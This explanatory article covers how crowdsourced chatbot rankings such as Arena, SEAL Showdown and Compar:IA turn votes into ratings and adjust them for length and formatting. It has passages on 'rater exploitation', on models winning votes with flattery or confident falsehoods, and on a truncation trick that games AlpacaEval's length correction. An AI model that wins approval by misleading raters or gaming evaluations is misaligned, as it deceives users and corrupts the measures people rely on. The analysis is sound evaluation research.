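# Style, length and formatting biases in crowdsourced rankings of frontier AI models

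## What does a crowdsourced model ranking measure?

A crowdsourced ranking orders AI models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, by the votes of people who compare their answers. A visitor to a website types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Software then turns these votes into one score per model. Most other tests of AI models use a fixed list of questions and mark the replies against an answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two main reasons for preferring votes: fixed questions leak into the data on which developers train later models, and many things that people ask a chatbot have no single right answer.

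That paper describes the largest of these rankings, now called Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, one of several projects run by a research collective named LMSYS. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) records the ranking's move to its own website in September 2024. McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reports that in 2025 the ranking's leaders formed a company, Arena Intelligence, and adopted the brand name LMArena. In January 2026 the company shortened the name to Arena, saying the platform had outgrown the letters "LM". All three names refer to the same ranking.

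Other organisations run their own arenas. The French government offers Compar:IA, a public site where people put a question to two unnamed models and say which reply they prefer. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, runs SEAL Showdown. Showdown occasionally interrupts a user's ordinary chat to offer a second answer from a rival model, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

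### From prompt to vote

Arena calls one comparison a battle. The user enters any prompt, and two models' replies appear side by side, labelled A and B. In *How It Works*, Arena asks users to decide "which answer best fits your needs". They can vote for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", or continue the conversation with both models until they prefer one. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they saw no way to get a large and changing crowd to follow one marking scheme.

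Users do not always pick a winner. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an independent draft by an economist at the University of Toronto, analysed 241,768 battles from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025 that Arena had released. In the English-language battles, users chose A in 33.6% of cases and B in 34.5%, declared a tie in 17.2% and rejected both answers in 14.7%. The share of rejections fell from 18.8% in the earlier period to 11.4% in the later one. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes must have followed the first pair of answers.

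The site reveals which models wrote the replies only after the user votes. A user who knew the names beforehand could vote for a favourite company. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the reveal do not count towards the ranking, and Chiang and colleagues describe a filter that removes conversations containing the name of a model or its developer.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from battles that began as direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model. It converts a tenth of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the prompts in these battles are longer and harder and include more coding. It also reports that users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to. Arena estimates both effects and subtracts them from the ratings. Neither has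 anything to do with the quality of an answer, which suggests that votes are easily influenced by things voters would not give as reasons.

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would be unfair, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena therefore pools the votes and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, a statistical model from 1952 for contests between pairs. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that A beats B is

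P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Equal strengths give a chance of one half. As A's lead grows, the chance climbs towards certainty without reaching it.

The software estimates the strengths from the votes by finding the set that makes the recorded results most likely. Each battle adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual result. A win that the formula put at 90% adds about 0.1, and one that it put at 10% adds about 2.3. The software chooses the strengths with the smallest total penalty. Because the site shows some pairs of models more often than others, Chiang and colleagues weight each battle by the inverse of the probability that its pair would come up, so that frequent pairings do not dominate the result. A policy that the company published under its earlier name, LMArena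 (2025), keeps this reweighting and requires at least 1,000 votes on a model before it joins the public list.

The last step changes only the units. Arena describes multiplying the strengths by 400 and adding 1,000, so that they fall in the familiar range of chess ratings. The chess scale counts in powers of ten, where the formula above counts in powers of e, and on that scale the chance of a win becomes

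P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

with R_A and R_B as the two ratings. Suppose that A stands at 1,500 and B at 1,400. The difference of 100, divided by 400, is 0.25, and ten to the power 0.25 is about 1.78. The odds on A are then 1.78 to 1, and 1.78 divided by 2.78 gives 64%. A lead of 100 points thus means that A should take 64% of the votes that name a winner. (The base makes a difference: anyone who applied the factor of 400 with e in place of 10 would get 56%.) A lead of 200 points squares the odds, to 3.16 to 1, or 76%. At the top of Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026, where Arena (2026) showed Gemini 4 Carbon seven points clear of the next model, the expected share is 51%.

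The formula covers only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. Scale AI counts a tie as half a win for each model. Under that rule, the 64% is a share of points, as in a chess tournament, not of outright wins.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every model would change no prediction. A rating of 1,500 therefore does not correspond to any fixed level of quality, and a model's rating can fall because better opponents have arrived, even if the model has not become worse. The formula also gives each model a single strength for all prompts, which can hide large differences in performance between topics. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on sets of 30 prompts, using another AI model as the judge in place of voters. GPT-4 won about 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python and about 53% on film recommendations.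 Changing the proportions of those two kinds of prompt would therefore change the gap between the models' ratings, even if the models stayed the same.

### Who votes, and on what

The proportions depend on who votes. Anyone may vote on Arena as often as they like, and the voters are not a sample drawn from any wider population. The FAQ describes a community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and presents reaching beyond "just expert opinion" as a strength. Chiang and colleagues, writing when the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the newest models. Caoui likewise describes a specialised group of engineers, researchers and technically minded early adopters, who may notice small differences in quality or formatting more readily than the general public. Since Chiang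 and colleagues wrote, Arena has grown to more than ten million monthly users by its own count in 2026, and its user base may have broadened.

More is known about the prompts than about the people who write them. In the English battles that Caoui classified, 37% of prompts sought information, 19% concerned writing and 15% asked for practical guidance. Another 21% concerned coding or mathematics. Caoui cites a separate study of general ChatGPT users, in which the share of such technical prompts fell from 12% in 2024 to about 5% in 2025. English accounted for 77% of Arena's conversations in the first months and 53% in Caoui's data.

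Scale AI publishes more about its voters. Their median age is 31, and 89% hold a college degree. But voters with degrees still judge answers outside their field as laypeople, as when a lawyer asks about a Python error.

Neither site requires voters to know the right answer or look anything up, and people often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer. To check the crowd's votes, Chiang and colleagues gave graduate students a sample of battles and told them to verify the models' claims with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. The researchers attributed most of the remaining difference between crowd and experts to users who had made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Some ordinary voters surely check claims too, but the regression gives their votes the same weight as votes cast after a glance at the screen.

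### Preference, style, correctness and exploitation

A hypothetical battle helps separate several things that a single vote combines. A user writes that a jacket costs 80 euros after a 20% discount and asks for the original price. Model A replies in one line that it was 100 euros, because 80 is 80% of 100. Model B uses a heading and numbered steps, claims that because the shop took off 20%, adding 20% back restores the old price, and puts its answer of 96 euros in bold. The user votes for B.

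A vote records which answer the user preferred at the time. That preference remains a fact about the user even if they later regret the vote.

For these rankings, style means the countable properties of an answer's form. B's reply is longer than A's and has a heading, a numbered list and a bold passage, all of which A's lacks. A program can count these properties without interpreting the text about jackets. In ordinary speech, style also includes tone and warmth, but these are harder to count.

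Whether an answer is correct does not depend on what the voter thinks of it. A is right because the discount took 20 euros off a price of 100, whereas B added back 20% of the reduced price, which is only 16 euros. Judging answers to harder questions requires qualified experts, a known solution or a check of each claim.

Rater exploitation occurs when features of a model's answer win a user's vote by leading the user (the rater) to misjudge the answer. For example, a user might take numbered steps as a sign of careful work and not check the arithmetic. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a developer who trains a model to win votes may reinforce such features without knowing why they win.

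But the user might have cast the same vote because they mistakenly believe that adding 20% back undoes a 20% discount. They would then have picked 96 euros in any layout, and the formatting would have contributed nothing to the mistake. Arena's data contain a win for B in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to show the wrong answer to comparable users with and without its formatting and see whether the votes changed.

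It can be reasonable to prefer a well-formatted answer. If B's numbered steps had led to 100 euros, a vote for B would have been sensible, since the user could follow the method and apply it to the next discount. Caoui estimates that bold text, tables and lists raise the appeal of an answer most when people are looking for information or practical guidance, tasks in which finding the relevant line quickly is part of what makes an answer useful. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) also treats how a model says something as a legitimate part of what people prefer. Clear layout becomes a problem when it hides an error and leaves the reader with a false belief.

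Arena can adjust its ratings for length and formatting, a procedure it calls style control, but the adjusted ratings still measure what people prefer. A voter who shares B's misunderstanding will still vote for B. Arena has begun to treat accuracy as a separate quantity. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists, for July of that year, a way of ranking models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by human preference.

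Every model therefore has a standing with the crowd and a standing on correctness. If both are put on a common scale, the amount by which the first exceeds the second is the model's preference–correctness gap. This gap could be wider or narrower for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, than for weaker ones. Stronger models make fewer errors, which leaves less for good presentation to hide. But the errors that remain may be the ones ordinary readers are least able to catch, and the prose around them is likely to be more persuasive. If the gap is wider for frontier models, a ranking made of votes may not reveal it, because a model can earn the same rating by being right or by looking right.

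## How does style control work, and what does an adjusted rating mean?

Style control is Arena's method for estimating how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS introduced it in August 2024, when it seemed hard to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS described two hypothetical models that could end up with the same rating. One is accurate and good at code but answers tersely, while the other is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery and well-formatted replies. LMSYS therefore added length and formatting to the rating calculation, as influences on the vote separate from the strength of the models.

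### Adding style to the regression

The calculation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, written as a logistic regression, a standard tool for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Each battle is a row in a table with one column per model. The row has a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. It also records whether the left-hand model won. The software finds a weight for each column, which is that model's strength. If A is on the left and B is on the right, the weighted sum is a − b, where a and b are their strengths. This sum equals the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's.

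To this table LMSYS added four columns for style features: an answer's length in tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Models mark the last three in Markdown, a notation of plain symbols such as asterisks for bold type, which a program can easily count. The log-odds now have two parts:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + (c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

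Each z measures how much A's answer differs from B's in one feature. Each c is a style coefficient, the weight the software gives to that difference.

For length, the software subtracts B's token count from A's and divides the result by the sum of the two counts:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divides the difference in token counts by their sum because the same difference matters more between short answers. If A has 520 tokens and B has 500, a reader would hardly notice the difference of 20, and the value is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. If A has 40 tokens and B has 20, the value is 20/60, or about 0.33. The value lies between −1 and 1, and it changes sign if the two answers swap sides.

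LMSYS uses the same formula for headers, bold passages and lists, but it suits these counts less well because one header against none gives 1, the highest possible value, and so do ten. In SEAL Showdown, Scale AI instead uses plain differences, so 20 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. Neither choice is obviously right, and the adjusted ratings depend somewhat on which one is used.

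The software then standardises each feature, so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies across battles. This makes the coefficients comparable. If the raw value for length had a standard deviation of 0.33, for example, one standard deviation of extra length would mean an answer twice as long as the other one.

Finally, the software estimates the model strengths and the style coefficients together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most likely. If it estimated the effect of length first, it would attribute wins to length that were really due to the strength of models that happen to write a lot. Estimating the strengths first would cause the opposite error, attributing the effect of length to those models' strength. The joint fit also divides the effect of style among the individual features. For example, longer answers have room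 for more lists, and LMSYS's coefficient on lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression included length.

### From a coefficient to rating points

In LMSYS's fit with all four features, the coefficient on length was 0.249. If models A and B have equal adjusted strength, so that a − b is zero, and their answers have the same formatting but A's is one standard deviation longer, the log-odds of a win for A are 0.249. The odds are then e^0.249, or about 1.28 to 1, which gives A a 56% chance of winning (1.28 / 2.28).

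Multiplying log-odds by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.303) converts them to rating points. One unit of log-odds therefore equals about 174 points, and 0.249 units equal about 43. Two standard deviations of extra length would add about 87 points, which corresponds to a 62% chance of winning.

Extra length can offset a real difference in strength. If A were 43 points weaker than B but wrote one standard deviation more, the formula would predict an even split of the votes. An unadjusted ranking would put the two models level, whereas style control would put B 43 points ahead. In general, the adjustment lowers ratings most for models whose answers are much longer than their opponents' and raises them most for models whose answers are much shorter.

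### Telling strength from habit

If a model writes long answers and wins often, the votes can show how much of its success comes from length only because its answers vary in length. It may write twice as much as its rival in one battle and slightly less in the next.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 battles between A and B, half have answers of equal length, and each model wins 500 of those. In the other half, A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and A wins 562. A wins 53% overall, so the plain Bradley–Terry model would rate it about 22 points higher than B. The regression with a length term would rate the two models equally, because A has no advantage when the lengths match. A's extra wins in the other half yield a length coefficient of about 0.249.

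Suppose that A's answer is one standard deviation longer in every battle, and that A wins 56% of the time. A might be 43 points stronger, with length having no effect. The models might be equally strong, with length adding 43 points. A might even be 43 points weaker, with length adding 87. These combinations predict the same votes, so the regression can't distinguish between them.

In a separate post on extensions of the Bradley–Terry model, Arena describes a common remedy for such cases. Regularisation adds a small penalty for large coefficients, which leaves only one best solution. But the penalty then determines how the credit is split between strength and length, because the votes fit every split equally well.

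Arena's real data are less extreme, because hundreds of models share one length coefficient. If A's answers hardly vary in length, the software can still estimate how voters respond to length from other models' battles and apply that estimate to A. This is reasonable if voters respond to A's extra text as they do to other models'. Style control will lower A's rating too much if A's long answers consist of useful examples while most long answers are padded, and it may lower the rating too little if A pads more than most.

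Borrowing would not help if every model had its own fixed answer length. For moderate differences in length, (A − B) / (A + B) is close to half the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths. (For an answer twice as long, the figures are 0.33 and 0.35.) With fixed lengths, each logarithm would be a constant for each model, so the columns for the models could reproduce the length column almost perfectly. The estimate of the length effect would be very unstable because it would rest on the small discrepancy that remained.

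So variation is necessary but not enough. In the example of the 2,000 battles, the length coefficient measures the effect of length only if A's long answers are otherwise as good as its short ones. They may well not be, because a model may write more on subjects where its answers are more accurate, or when it works through a problem.

### Is length a distortion or part of the quality?

Statisticians call a variable a confounder if it influences both a supposed cause and its outcome, and so makes the two look more closely related than they are. LMSYS calls length a confounder and hopes that including it in the regression will make a model's strength better reflect its "intrinsic ability". It also says that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. The term does not fit perfectly, because length cannot influence which model wrote the answer; the model determines the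 length.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treated length as a mediator, a variable that lies on the path from a cause to its effect. LMSYS cited the paper as a precedent for Arena's style control. AlpacaEval was an automatic test that compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Another instance of GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers in place of human voters.

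The judge's verdicts strongly favoured long answers. When the researchers told the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

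- the difference between the two models
- the difference in length, scaled so that very large differences add little
- the difficulty of the instruction

They then set the length term to zero and calculated the win rate from the other two terms. The baseline model's adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. The remaining loss with the concise instruction may be partly genuine, since a model that has to be brief may leave out something useful.

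In mediation terms, the unadjusted win rate measures the total effect of choosing one model over another. The adjusted rate estimates a controlled direct effect, the part that would remain if length were held equal. The same distinction applies to Arena's ratings. An unadjusted rating predicts how often people would prefer a model's answers as written, while an adjusted rating estimates how often they would prefer them if competing answers matched in length and formatting. Dubois and colleagues call this matching a simplifying assumption. It is awkward because a terse model might have nothing worthwhile to add if it had to write more.

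Adjusting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports length control less than it may seem to, because Arena's own ratings were not yet adjusted in early 2024. The adjustment brought the AI judge closer to human voters' preferences, including their bias toward length, most likely because the judge had favoured length more than the voters did. The correlation does not show whether either ranking agreed with correctness.

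The adjustment can remove a distortion or some of the quality, depending on what the extra length contains. In the earlier example of the jacket that costs 80 euros after a 20% discount, one model answers "100 euros" and stops. Another writes that the sale price is 80% of the original, divides 80 by 0.8 to get 100 and checks that 20% of 100 is 20. This longer answer is better for anyone who wants to understand or check the result. A third model writes the same number of lines, but its numbered steps lead to the wrong answer, 96 euros. If the two long answers have the same counts of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists, style control makes the same deduction from both.

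The worked solution also shows how length can fill both roles. Its length may win votes because the extra text explains the result, or because a long answer looks thorough even to someone who does not read it. The coefficient of 0.249 combines the two effects. If, for example, 0.15 of it came from useful explanation and the rest from looking thorough, about 26 of the 43 points in the worked example would reflect real quality, and style control would be wrong to remove them. The true proportions cannot be determined from the published coefficients.

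LMSYS acknowledged this problem in its original post. It described the analysis as observational, meaning that nobody had randomly assigned lengths to answers, and noted that step-by-step reasoning, for example, might make an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. The version of the post now on Arena's site, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, keeps the caveat and still describes the trials as a plan.

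The risk of adjusting away quality is easiest to see with loading time, which Scale AI controls for but Arena's original method does not. In SEAL Showdown, slower answers tend to win. Scale AI suggests that users may unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of careful thought, and corrects for it. But some models are slow because they spend extra computation on reasoning before they reply, which Scale AI found helped Claude models on harder prompts but made little difference on easier ones. Correcting for loading time lowers these "thinking" versions in the ranking, and may remove some of the benefit of their reasoning from their ratings. Scale AI says that unmeasured factors might explain the link between waiting and winning.

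Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit the adjustment. The developer cuts nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because bad results then coincide with short answers, a simple regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do very well at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the unadjusted win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. A mild penalty on the length coefficient reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

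They also tested a simpler correction, which averages a model's win rate when its answer was longer with its win rate when its answer was shorter. The same trick raised that score by 40.8 percentage points. If only a few of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, those few still count for half of the score, so the score can be high if they are all good.

AlpacaEval estimated a separate length coefficient for each model, which gave a developer direct influence over it. Arena estimates its coefficient from the battles of all models together, so one model's answers should hardly move it. This assumes, however, that voters reward length equally for every model and task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently in its ranking of models that search the web. It returned that ranking to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference. Style may also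 matter differently across tasks within the text ranking, such as answering a factual question and writing a poem, but a single coefficient can only capture an average.

### What the four features leave out

The four features do not measure tone, confidence, flattery or invented detail. Suppose the model that gave 96 euros for the jacket also praises the user for a sharp question, shows no doubt about its answer and falsely adds that shops always calculate discounts this way. The praise and the false claim take up perhaps twenty tokens. Style control removes the average benefit of twenty tokens, so if the claim wins votes because it sounds knowledgeable, most of that advantage remains.

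If a model regularly wins votes with confident falsehoods, those wins raise its own coefficient, and so its rating, because the regression has no variable for such falsehoods. An adjusted rating therefore still includes the effect of any persuasive habit that the measured features do not capture. The length coefficient will partly absorb the effect of a habit that usually accompanies long answers, but a model can also flatter or bluff in short ones.

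Arena can add other features to the regression if it can turn them into numbers. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues did this for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They counted the emojis in each answer and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assign the answer's tone to one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and judge only how the chatbot expressed itself. They then added the emoji count and the five classes to the regression alongside length and formatting. The coefficients were positive for positive tones and negative for neutral ones.

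The classifier can mislabel an answer, and its classes are so broad that a friendly, correct explanation and a flattering, wrong one could both count as "very positive". The right tone also depends on the request. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them for fun. In those battles, a harsh answer is what the user wanted, and adjusting for tone would remove some of the model's credit for giving it. Like LMSYS, Chen and colleagues warned that their analysis was observational and that a positive tone might go together with better answers.

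Arena's corrections of May 2026, for position and for a shared developer in battles that began as direct chats, use the same method for influences that lie outside the answer. Arena added one term for each effect to the regressions behind its text, vision, search and document rankings. With these terms, the formula becomes

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + style terms + p × position + d × shared developer

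The position term applies only to battles that began as direct chats. Answer A is on the left, so p measures the advantage of the left position. For the shared developer, one coding that would suit the formula is 1 if only A comes from the same developer as the earlier model, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The software estimates p and d together with everything else, so the advantages they measure no longer count towards the models' strengths. Scale AI similarly includes a constant, which captures any general advantage of one side, and an indicator for the model the user was already chatting with.

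These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, because length is part of the answer itself and may be justified. The developer correction is particularly important for fairness. Without it, a company's ratings would rise just because many people had already chosen its models for direct chats, which would give those models an advantage in later battles.

Counting features of an answer can't control for invented detail, because a false claim can have the same length, formatting and tone as a true one. A person or another program has to check whether the claims are true, as Arena's newer factuality ranking attempts to do.

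### Which rating do readers see?

For the first months, style control was optional. A copy of the ranking from early 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, shows the style-controlled rank in a second column, after the ordinary rank. An early version of xAI's Grok 3 is first in the ordinary ranking and third with style control.

The adjusted ratings have been the default view since May 2025, and several sources indicate that they still are for text. Arena's changelog, which runs from July 2025 to late October 2026, records no return to unadjusted text ratings. The August 2025 note about the search ranking would make little sense unless style control was already the normal setting elsewhere. In its FAQ, Arena says in the present tense that it extends the Bradley–Terry model for style control. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the software that calculates the site's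 rankings, also describes extending the model for this purpose.

A small exchange from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti complained that a model in the top ten on Arena's site was missing from Arena's published file of style-controlled text ratings. An Arena employee updated the file without objecting to the comparison between the site and the file.

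The text ranking therefore almost certainly shows adjusted ratings unless the page is labeled otherwise. If so, the seven-point gap between the top two models in November 2026 estimates how they would compare if their answers had equal length and formatting. Someone choosing a chatbot will get its answers at their usual length, so the unadjusted rating may be the better guide to which answers people like.

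## How strongly do length and formatting go with winning votes?

In analyses of Arena, SEAL Showdown and Compar:IA, longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win, but the analyses differ on which features matter most. In Arena's 2024 analysis, length had a far larger coefficient than any kind of formatting. In a 2026 analysis of Compar:IA's votes, bold text was slightly more strongly associated with winning than length. Much of this difference may come from how each analysis scales its features.

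### Arena in 2024 and 2025

LMSYS called length the dominant factor and the formatting effects "second order". The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold passages. An increase of one standard deviation in length corresponded to about 43 rating points, while the same increase in all three kinds of formatting together corresponded to only about 13.

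Five models shared sixth place in the ordinary ranking at the time. Adjusting for length and formatting spread them between fourth and eighteenth place:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
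| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed in first place whichever features the regression included. In Arena's category of hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth place to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

Adjusting for formatting moved some models further in the ranking than the small formatting coefficients would suggest. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, rose from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS adjusted for length alone, but to 8th when it adjusted for formatting alone. A weak effect can matter a lot for a model whose formatting differs greatly from its opponents'. The coefficients on bold and headers, like the one on lists, were larger when the regression left out length, at 0.056 and 0.044.

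When Chen and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression in April 2025, the older coefficients hardly changed. They were 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold. For tone, the coefficients were 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for mildly negative ones. If the tone classes are on the same scale as the other features, the gap between neutral and very positive is less than a quarter of the coefficient for length. The coefficient for the number of emojis was close to zero (−0.004).

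Tone appears to matter much more in simple win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and mildly negative ones 78% of the time. These rates don't adjust for other differences between the answers, including their length and the strength of the models that wrote them. When Chen and colleagues left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient on very positive answers rose to 0.042 and the one on neutral answers fell to −0.046, so part of the apparent effect of tone came from those features.

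When the regression controlled for both style and tone, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking. Claude 3.7, which Chen and colleagues describe as more subdued, rose noticeably.

### Length in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI reports a very strong link between length and winning in SEAL Showdown. The answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the side an answer appeared on made no difference, the remaining 13% were ties and the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that weren't ties.

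That would correspond to a lead of about 210 rating points, but 2,000 tokens is a very large difference. By Caoui's count, the average answer on Arena had 995 tokens in the spring and summer of 2025. Scale AI's percentages are also simple win rates, so part of the advantage may come from strong models that happen to write a lot.

Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers in Showdown, and adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 moved up from second to share first.

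Formatting mattered most for two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which did not consistently use Markdown when Scale AI called them through OpenAI's API. Scale AI showed users the answers without changing them. Adjusting for Markdown moved o3 from ninth place to fifth, but it returned to ninth when Scale AI also adjusted for length and loading time. o4-mini gained points but did not move up in the ranking. A model can evidently lose votes because of how a site connects to it.

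Some of the link between length and winning arises because better models write longer answers. Liu (2026), a blog post on about 98,000 Arena battles, tried to remove this influence by looking at evenly matched models. It first predicted the winner of each battle from eleven features of the text, such as word count, bold passages and hedging, without using the models' identities. Given a random win and a random loss, the predictions ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

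Liu then looked only at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The accuracy fell to 58.5%. The coefficient on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, so most of the apparent effect of length disappeared once the models were about equally strong. An accuracy of 58.5% is only modestly better than guessing, so the measured features leave most of the outcome unexplained, even though Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models.

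### Compar:IA in 2026

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, all of which named a winner. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and the other two authors are at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. For every battle, they reconstructed the text the user could see when voting, leaving out hidden reasoning and anything the models wrote later. Their ranking covers the 116 models with at least 100 battles.

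Besides formatting and length, Zilinskas and colleagues measured other features, such as vocabulary variety, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Over a whole answer, this ratio falls as the text gets longer, because common words recur. They therefore calculated it in a 50-token window that moves through the answer, which made it almost unrelated to total length.

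They fitted each formatting feature alone, then all five together, then all five with length and the language measures. Every fit also included the models' strengths. The figures below give the change in the odds of winning for one standard deviation more of a feature:

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
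| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Between two equally rated models, the 19% for bold raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. The 11% for bold in the last column is equivalent to about 18 points, the 8.3% for length to about 14, and the 16.8% for vocabulary variety to about 27. The figures for lists in the last column and code blocks in the middle column are too small to distinguish from zero.

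Together, these modest effects change ranks substantially. With all the features in the regression, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3, whose answers are more concise, rose 43. Adjusting for formatting alone had a smaller effect. It moved Mistral Large from third place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th, but the adjusted ratings still had a correlation of 0.985 with the ordinary ones. Ranks can change this much despite such a high correlation because many models in the middle of a list have similar ratings.

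### Why the estimates shrink

The figure for bold falls from 27% to 11% because answers with many bold passages also tend to be long and to have headers and lists. If the regression contains only bold, the estimate for bold also includes the average effect of everything that usually accompanies it.

The fall in LMSYS's coefficient on lists, from 0.111 without length to 0.031 with it, allows a rough calculation. In a regression of this kind, the two figures are related approximately as follows:

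coefficient without length = coefficient with length + (coefficient on length × extra length that goes with extra lists)

The coefficient on length is 0.249, so the last factor has to be about 0.32, since 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32 is about 0.111. This means that an answer with one standard deviation more lists was typically about a third of a standard deviation longer, with headers and bold passages held equal. The formula is exact only for ordinary linear regression, but it shows how the coefficient on lists could more than triple without any change in how voters responded to lists.

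Models with high win rates also tend to use more bold and more varied vocabulary, so a regression that leaves out which model wrote an answer attributes to those habits some of the effect of the models' other strengths. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the models' strengths from their full regression, the figure for bold rose from 11.0% to 29.1% and the one for vocabulary variety from 16.8% to 32.3%.

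The full regression uses only 127,092 battles because some answers lacked a language measurement. This change of sample doesn't explain the final drop in the figure for bold. On those same battles, the figure was 20.4% with formatting alone and 11.0% with everything included.

The smaller figure compares answers that are alike in every other measured respect. Such pairs may be rare, so this figure is not necessarily the true effect of bold. The larger figure describes what usually happens when one answer has more bold, including the effect of whatever comes with it. Neither figure measures the effect of adding bold to a finished answer. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether formatting features strengthen each other, as they might if bold helped most in an answer with headers, but found no reliable evidence of this in any of the ten pairs of features.

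### Is it length or bold?

In the 2024 Arena fit, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 28%, and one standard deviation of extra bold raised them by 2%. In the full Compar:IA fit, the figures were 8% for length and 11% for bold. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their coefficients can't be compared numerically with Arena's, because the two analyses measure differences between answers in different ways. The figures therefore don't show that French voters care less about length, or that voters everywhere have come to care more about bold.

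Compar:IA's analysis uses the plain difference in length between two answers, while LMSYS's formula gives the same difference more weight when the answers are short. If voters notice proportional differences, LMSYS's measure will capture the effect of length better and give it a larger coefficient.

Compar:IA's data suggest that extra length is more strongly associated with winning among shorter answers. For these, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. LMSYS's formula works less well for bold, since when one answer has no bold passages, it treats the other the same whether it has one or ten.

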